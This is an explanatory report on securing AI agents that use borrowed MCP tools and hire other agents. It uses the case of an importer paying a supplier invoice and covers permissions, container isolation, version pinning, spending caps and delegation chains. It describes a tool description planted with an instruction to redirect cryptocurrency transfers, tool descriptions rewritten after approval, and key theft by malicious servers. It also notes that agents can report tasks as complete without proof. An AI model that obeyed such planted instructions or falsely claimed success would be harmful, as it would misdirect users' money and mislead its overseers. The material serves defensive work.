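Ordinary tests check whether a tool gives the right answer, so an unsafe tool can pass them. For example, an archive tool that works on normal files also needs to be tested on a malicious one. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool before storing it and having a model check it again whenever the agent uses it in a new setting, but they have not tested this proposal.

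There is better evidence for testing and reviewing tools before storing them. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) finds that skill collections with a real check on new entries usually perform better than those that accept whatever the agent proposes. At Amazon, a replacement tool has to pass the held-back tests and a manual review. Tools are also versioned, so engineers can go back to an earlier version. The importer's owner may not be able to review code, but could check the tool's results on a few unusual invoices.

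Tools also need review after they are stored, because what they depend on can change. One of Amazon's data sources switched without warning from percentages (75) to decimals (0.75). The tool kept running, and a monitoring agent noticed the change only because the logged values had shifted.

Agents rarely discard tools on their own. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a ratchet, in which a dangerous tool that proves useful stays in the library indefinitely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some systems merge or remove stored tools as the library grows. But if these systems keep the tools that agents use most, an unsafe tool that is used often will stay in the library.

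An expiry date applies to a tool regardless of its popularity. The assistant could stop using its invoice reader after six months unless the reader passed its tests again, including tests on recent invoices. The reader could still misread invoices for months between tests, so the assistant should also compare each amount with the supplier's earlier bills and ask the owner about large differences. For example, it would check with the owner before paying a bill for 4.25 zł from a supplier that usually charges thousands.

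## Limiting what a borrowed tool or agent may do

An assistant that writes its own invoice reader still has to borrow a payment service. No check it can run beforehand rules out a bad choice, so the importer also needs to limit the damage a bad choice can do.

### The chance of a loss and its size

Suppose borrowing a component saves $2 of work each time and has a 0.1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. The expected loss is $10, so borrowing is a mistake. If the importer can cap the loss at $500, the expected loss falls to $0.50 and borrowing becomes worthwhile.

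| | No cap | $500 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.001 × $10,000 = $10 | 0.001 × $500 = $0.50 |
| Average gain per use | $2 − $10 = −$8 | $2 − $0.50 = $1.50 |
| Highest chance of loss at which borrowing pays | $2 / $10,000 = 0.02% | $2 / $500 = 0.4% |

The importer could try to find a safer component instead, but would have trouble proving that one was safe enough. Without a cap, the chance of a loss has to be below 1 in 5,000. To be 95% confident of that, someone would have to observe about 15,000 uses without a loss. Fifty firms with four invoices a month each would need more than six years. With the cap, about 750 uses would be enough, which the same firms would reach in under four months. Even a perfect record wouldn't rule out a later theft. A cap works from the first day, and the importer can set it without knowing anything about the publisher.

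The cap on losses has to cover everything the component can reach. A $500 payment limit doesn't cap the loss at $500 if the service can also copy the customer database. The controls also have to cost less than the $1.50 gain they make possible on each use. If the owner's time is worth $30 an hour, spending three minutes on each use would cancel that gain.

### Permissions and credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, a component gets only the access its task requires. For the importer, that means one PDF and one payment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that the most sensitive permissions also expire when the task ends. A thief can't use a stolen credential after it expires, but expiry doesn't stop a malicious document from tricking the assistant into misusing the credential during the task.

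Many MCP servers make this hard. Astrix, a security company, studied 5,200 of them in 2025 and found that 53% relied on long-lived keys and only 8.5% used OAuth, which can issue limited, temporary credentials (recounted in Doerrfeld, 2026, *7 Common MCP Security Flaws and Vulnerabilities*). MCP's rules have improved since it appeared in 2024, but Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up. Tomašev and colleagues point out that MCP has no built-in way to narrow a caller's access to a tool, for example to reading only certain files, so the service behind the tool has to offer that restriction.

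Narrow permissions for one component can also fail because of another. Clients usually keep their tools' keys in a plain text file. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* warns that any tool installed on the machine can read that file. The currency converter could therefore take the key to the bank account.

### Isolation with a list of permissions

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) limits what each MCP server can do by running it in a container, a sealed-off environment on the user's computer. Each server comes with a list of the permissions it needs, drawn from 18 types such as reading files, running commands and using the network. The design borrows from Android, where apps declare what they want to access.

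When the server first runs, the user limits these permissions to a chosen folder or web address. The container blocks everything else. If the server requests a type of access missing from its list, AgentBound stops it. Publishers don't have to change their servers.

Most existing servers have no such list, so the researchers had a language model write lists from the code of 296 popular servers, for about 17 cents each. They sent 96 to the servers' maintainers. The abstract reports 80.9% accuracy, but 74% of the maintainers never replied, and the figure is based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections. With so few verdicts, the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 92%.

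Two of the researchers also wrote lists by hand for 48 servers, which took about 20 minutes per list. The model's list matched theirs exactly for 28 servers. Of the 29 differences, 23 were permissions the model left out. Omissions are the safer mistake because they may stop a server from working but give it no extra access.

Bühler and colleagues then ran malicious servers in the containers. One server, which they had built themselves, tried to steal a key for logging in to other computers. When only the network was blocked, the server could read the key but not send it anywhere, and when file access was restricted, it couldn't read the key at all. Of 14 servers from two public collections, AgentBound stopped eight, failed to stop five and blocked only some of the last one's attacks. The containers added less than half a second to start-up and under a millisecond to each operation.

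The failures matter most for payments. One involved a clock tool whose description included an instruction for the model to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to another address. The container did not block the transfer because it went through a permitted tool to a permitted service. It would also allow a payment of 4,250 zł to the wrong account at a permitted bank.

Containers have two other gaps. AgentBound downloads and installs a package before it restricts the network, so malicious installation code may be able to send out anything already in the container. A container on the importer's computer also can't control a hosted service.

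### Who must secure a local launch

MCP doesn't isolate the servers that a client starts. To launch a local server, the client runs a command from its settings, and the two programs then exchange messages directly. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical design flaw in the official MCP software, because anyone who can change the command can run any program on the machine.

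ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* describes how OX found the problem. GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, let users supply the command for starting their own MCP server. The machine hosting the agent ran any command they supplied, even if no MCP server started. OX says it ran commands on six companies' live services this way, and it reported flaws in ten products.

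Anthropic, which created MCP, told OX this was "expected behavior" because a user has to approve the change to the settings. It later updated its security policy to urge caution with local launches, and said securing them was up to developers. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to find and fix the same weakness. It wants the official software to run only commands from an approved list, or only servers that declare in advance what they will run.

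Anthropic's answer fits someone who installs a server on their own computer. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* acknowledges that a malicious server can already do harm once it starts, and it leaves isolation to whoever runs the server. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that ARMO, another security company, argued that launching a server is no riskier than installing an npm package. OX's results for code editors partly support this view, since only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user.

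But the answer doesn't fit GPT Researcher, where a stranger could supply the command without the machine owner's approval. OX has the better argument about products like this, and a safer default would have protected many of them at once. OX, which sells protection against this problem, also estimated that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but that number is much less certain than the flaws it demonstrated.

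An approved list of commands might not solve it either. In one product, OX got around such a list by using the options of `npx`, a permitted program that downloads and runs npm packages. The list also wouldn't protect the importer from a malicious server that its own assistant had chosen, so the assistant needs isolation too. Cantina, a security company, notes that MCP's guidance calls for both isolation and the user's explicit consent when setting up local servers.

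### Pinning and allowlists

Isolation limits what a component can reach, but the component can still change after the owner approves it. Pinning prevents this for software on the importer's machine by accepting only the exact version that someone reviewed. Users who had pinned `postmark-mcp` to any of its first fifteen versions would have avoided the one that copied their email. Many clients instead accept new versions automatically. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that servers set to "latest" can fetch new code every time the agent loads them.

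Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. Someone has to review each new version and approve its hash. If nobody has time for that, the importer may stay on a version with a known flaw.

A hosted server is harder to pin because its operator controls the code. Totten (2026), in *A Remote MCP Server Can Rug Pull You*, points out that the operator can also rewrite a tool's description after approval, and the new text reaches the agent without warning. A client can save a hash of each description and ask the owner to approve the tool again if the description changes. This would catch new instructions to the agent, but not a change in what the service does with invoices.

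*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of change to show why one checkpoint isn't enough. A registry can check only what a publisher submits, so the application running the agent has to catch any later problems. The researchers compared 13 defences with 49 kinds of attack and found the weakest coverage in applications, network connections and registries. They judged the defences by their design, without testing them.

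An allowlist restricts the agent to components or web addresses that someone has approved, so the agent can't use a stranger's tool, however persuasive its description. This also removes much of the benefit of searching at runtime, because an unusual tool such as a Polish invoice service is the least likely to be on the list. A firm could allow new components for tasks that involve no private data or money, and require approved ones for other tasks. But an allowlist can't detect a compromised publisher. The altered Claude Code extension came through the listing of a company that most firms would have approved.

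### Approval and spending limits

A person should approve actions that the assistant can't undo, such as paying the supplier. With four invoices a month, the owner has time to check each payment properly. The approval request should show the account number beside the one on earlier invoices. The assistant's own software should produce the request, because a malicious service could write a misleading summary.

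Asking a person to approve every tool call would be worse than asking only about payments, because people soon stop reading the requests. Tomašev and colleagues suggest letting routine steps through and demanding more thought when the stakes are high or the outcome is uncertain. They also warn against using a person merely to take the blame, which happens when someone must approve decisions without enough information to judge them.

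A spending limit caps the loss even when the owner approves something by mistake. The importer could keep 5,000 zł in a separate account and give the assistant access to no other money. AP2, a payment protocol for agents, similarly supports a signed mandate that sets the most an agent may spend. But AP2 cannot check that an agent did the work or take the money back.

AgentValve ties the limit to trust. Suppose the importer trusts its accountant with 10,000 zł, and the accountant trusts a payment service with 5,000 zł. A payment of 4,250 zł reserves that amount on both links, leaving only 750 zł on the second. The importer can't send the service a second invoice through the accountant until it reports on the first. A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link worth 4,250 zł from the importer to the service. A bad report permanently removes the reserved amount.

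Fake accounts don't help the service, because they all share the same 5,000 zł. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the amount at risk was the same whether the attacker had one fake account or 10,000. When payments depended on the number of good reviews instead, the amount at risk grew with every account. A new service can buy some initial trust with a non-refundable fee equal to the amount it is trusted with, so a fraudster has to spend 500 zł for the chance to steal 500 zł.

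Recording a payment costs $0.04 to $0.21 in the simplest case. A bigger problem at present is that AgentValve refuses many legitimate payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, and tried 100 payments in it. At most half went through, and 44 would have failed under any routing rule because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In larger simulated networks with more links, nearly all payments succeeded.

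The limit covers only the amount at risk at any one time, so total losses can be higher. After ten good reports on invoices of this size, the importer's direct link to the service would be worth 42,500 zł, enough for the service to steal ten payments at once. If the importer doesn't report a theft before the deadline, AgentValve restores the trust and the service can steal again. AgentValve also works only for payments on a blockchain, so the separate bank account is the more practical limit for this firm.

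### When the borrowed component is another agent

These caps are harder to apply to an outside agent because it decides how to do the task and may hire other agents. Tomašev and colleagues describe four options for an agent with a task: do the work itself, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, hire an agent it already trusts, or hire one it has never worked with. Their paper is a proposal with no experiments.

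The choice depends largely on whether the agent can verify the result and reverse a mistake. If it can verify the result easily, it needs little trust in whoever does the work. If it can't, it needs a trusted agent or extensive supervision. Irreversible tasks need tighter limits either way. Private data is another reason to keep a task in-house, and for very small tasks, finding and checking another agent takes more effort than it saves. The table applies these ideas to the importer.

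| Task | Can the assistant verify it? | Can it reverse a mistake? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find today's exchange rate | Yes, with a second source | Yes | A new agent |
| Read the invoice total | Yes, against earlier bills | Yes, until it pays | Itself, or its own sub-agent |
| Decide how to record an unusual credit note | Not reliably | Usually, until the firm files its accounts | An agent it already trusts |
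| Pay the supplier | Only afterwards | Often not | The firm's own bank, with the owner's approval |

Tomašev and colleagues recommend splitting a task the assistant can't verify into parts it can. Paying an invoice involves reading the amount, matching the account number, preparing the order and sending the money. The assistant can check the first three steps before it does anything irreversible, so it could use borrowed tools or agents for those and send the money itself.

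### An invoice passed along a chain

Suppose the owner tells the assistant, A, to pay the 4,250 zł invoice by Friday if the goods have arrived. A hires B, an invoice agent, and B hires C, which makes transfers. This chain can cause problems with the owner's intent, the firm's data and the responsibility for a loss.

The owner's intent can get lost even if every agent is honest. A passes on the whole instruction, but B's order form has fields only for an amount, an account and a date. C receives an order to send 4,250 zł on Friday and does so, although the goods are still in Poland. Tomašev and colleagues argue that agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no rule, so small misunderstandings get passed down the chain. They want agents to question ambiguous requests, but the order C receives isn't ambiguous. A would do better to check for itself that the goods have been delivered before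 hiring anyone.

Data spreads more widely with each step. B needs the invoice, but C needs only the amount, the account number and a payment reference. If B forwards the whole email conversation, C also receives the importer's prices and contacts, and nobody can undo that disclosure.

The proposed remedy is for each agent to pass on less authority than it received. A could give B a digital token that allows it to read one PDF and make one payment of up to 4,250 zł to the supplier's account by Friday. B could remove access to the PDF before giving the token to C, but neither B nor C could add a permission. If C then tried to pay a different account, the bank would refuse. The bank would have to support such tokens. It would also have to count payments across all copies, because otherwise B could give the token to three agents and the importer might pay three times.

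Responsibility is the hardest to keep track of. If C steals the money, the importer's claim is against B, because the importer has no contract with C. B has to recover the loss from C. A can't watch C, so it relies on B's report, which may repeat C's claim that the payment succeeded. A2A doesn't solve this. Tomašev and colleagues found that it lets an agent mark a task as completed without proof.

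One proposal is to add "liability firebreaks", points in the chain where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that follows or stop and ask the owner for new authority. The first option protects the importer only up to the amount that agent can pay. The second protects the importer better but brings back the interruptions that delegation was supposed to avoid.

Longer chains also raise the expected loss. If B and C each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a loss, the combined chance is about 0.2%, and a shared $500 cap limits the expected loss to about $1. With six such agents, the expected loss could reach about $3, more than the $2 of work saved. If each agent has its own $500 limit, the total at risk could reach $3,000. A should therefore limit how many agents B may involve and set one spending limit for all of them.

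### What current guidance asks

Rostamzadeh and colleagues want marketplaces to check who published a component, whether anyone has altered it and which version they are distributing. Most fell well short of this in April, when OX got a test entry with a harmless payload into 9 of 11 MCP registries. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also lists missing integrity checks, supply-chain failures and poor logging among its main categories of threat. Poor logging can leave a firm unable to work out what a bad component did.

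Most of the advice for developers concerns connections and credentials. OX tells them to treat settings from outside as untrusted, run MCP servers in a sandbox and keep sensitive services off the public internet. Doerrfeld recommends a separate layer that stores and regularly replaces keys, to keep them out of code. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that the US National Security Agency named local launches and optional authentication as structural risks in guidance it issued in May, and again in June in joint guidance with the cybersecurity agency CISA.

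OX Security advises users to install servers only from official directories, deny them full access to the disk, watch which tools their agents call and keep affected software up to date. Official directories still require caution, because almost anyone can publish in the official MCP registry.

A firm can pin versions and still follow the advice to update. It can turn off automatic updates, read the publisher's security notices, and review and pin a new version when it fixes a flaw that affects the firm. A small importer could realistically do this for two or three components, but probably not for twenty.
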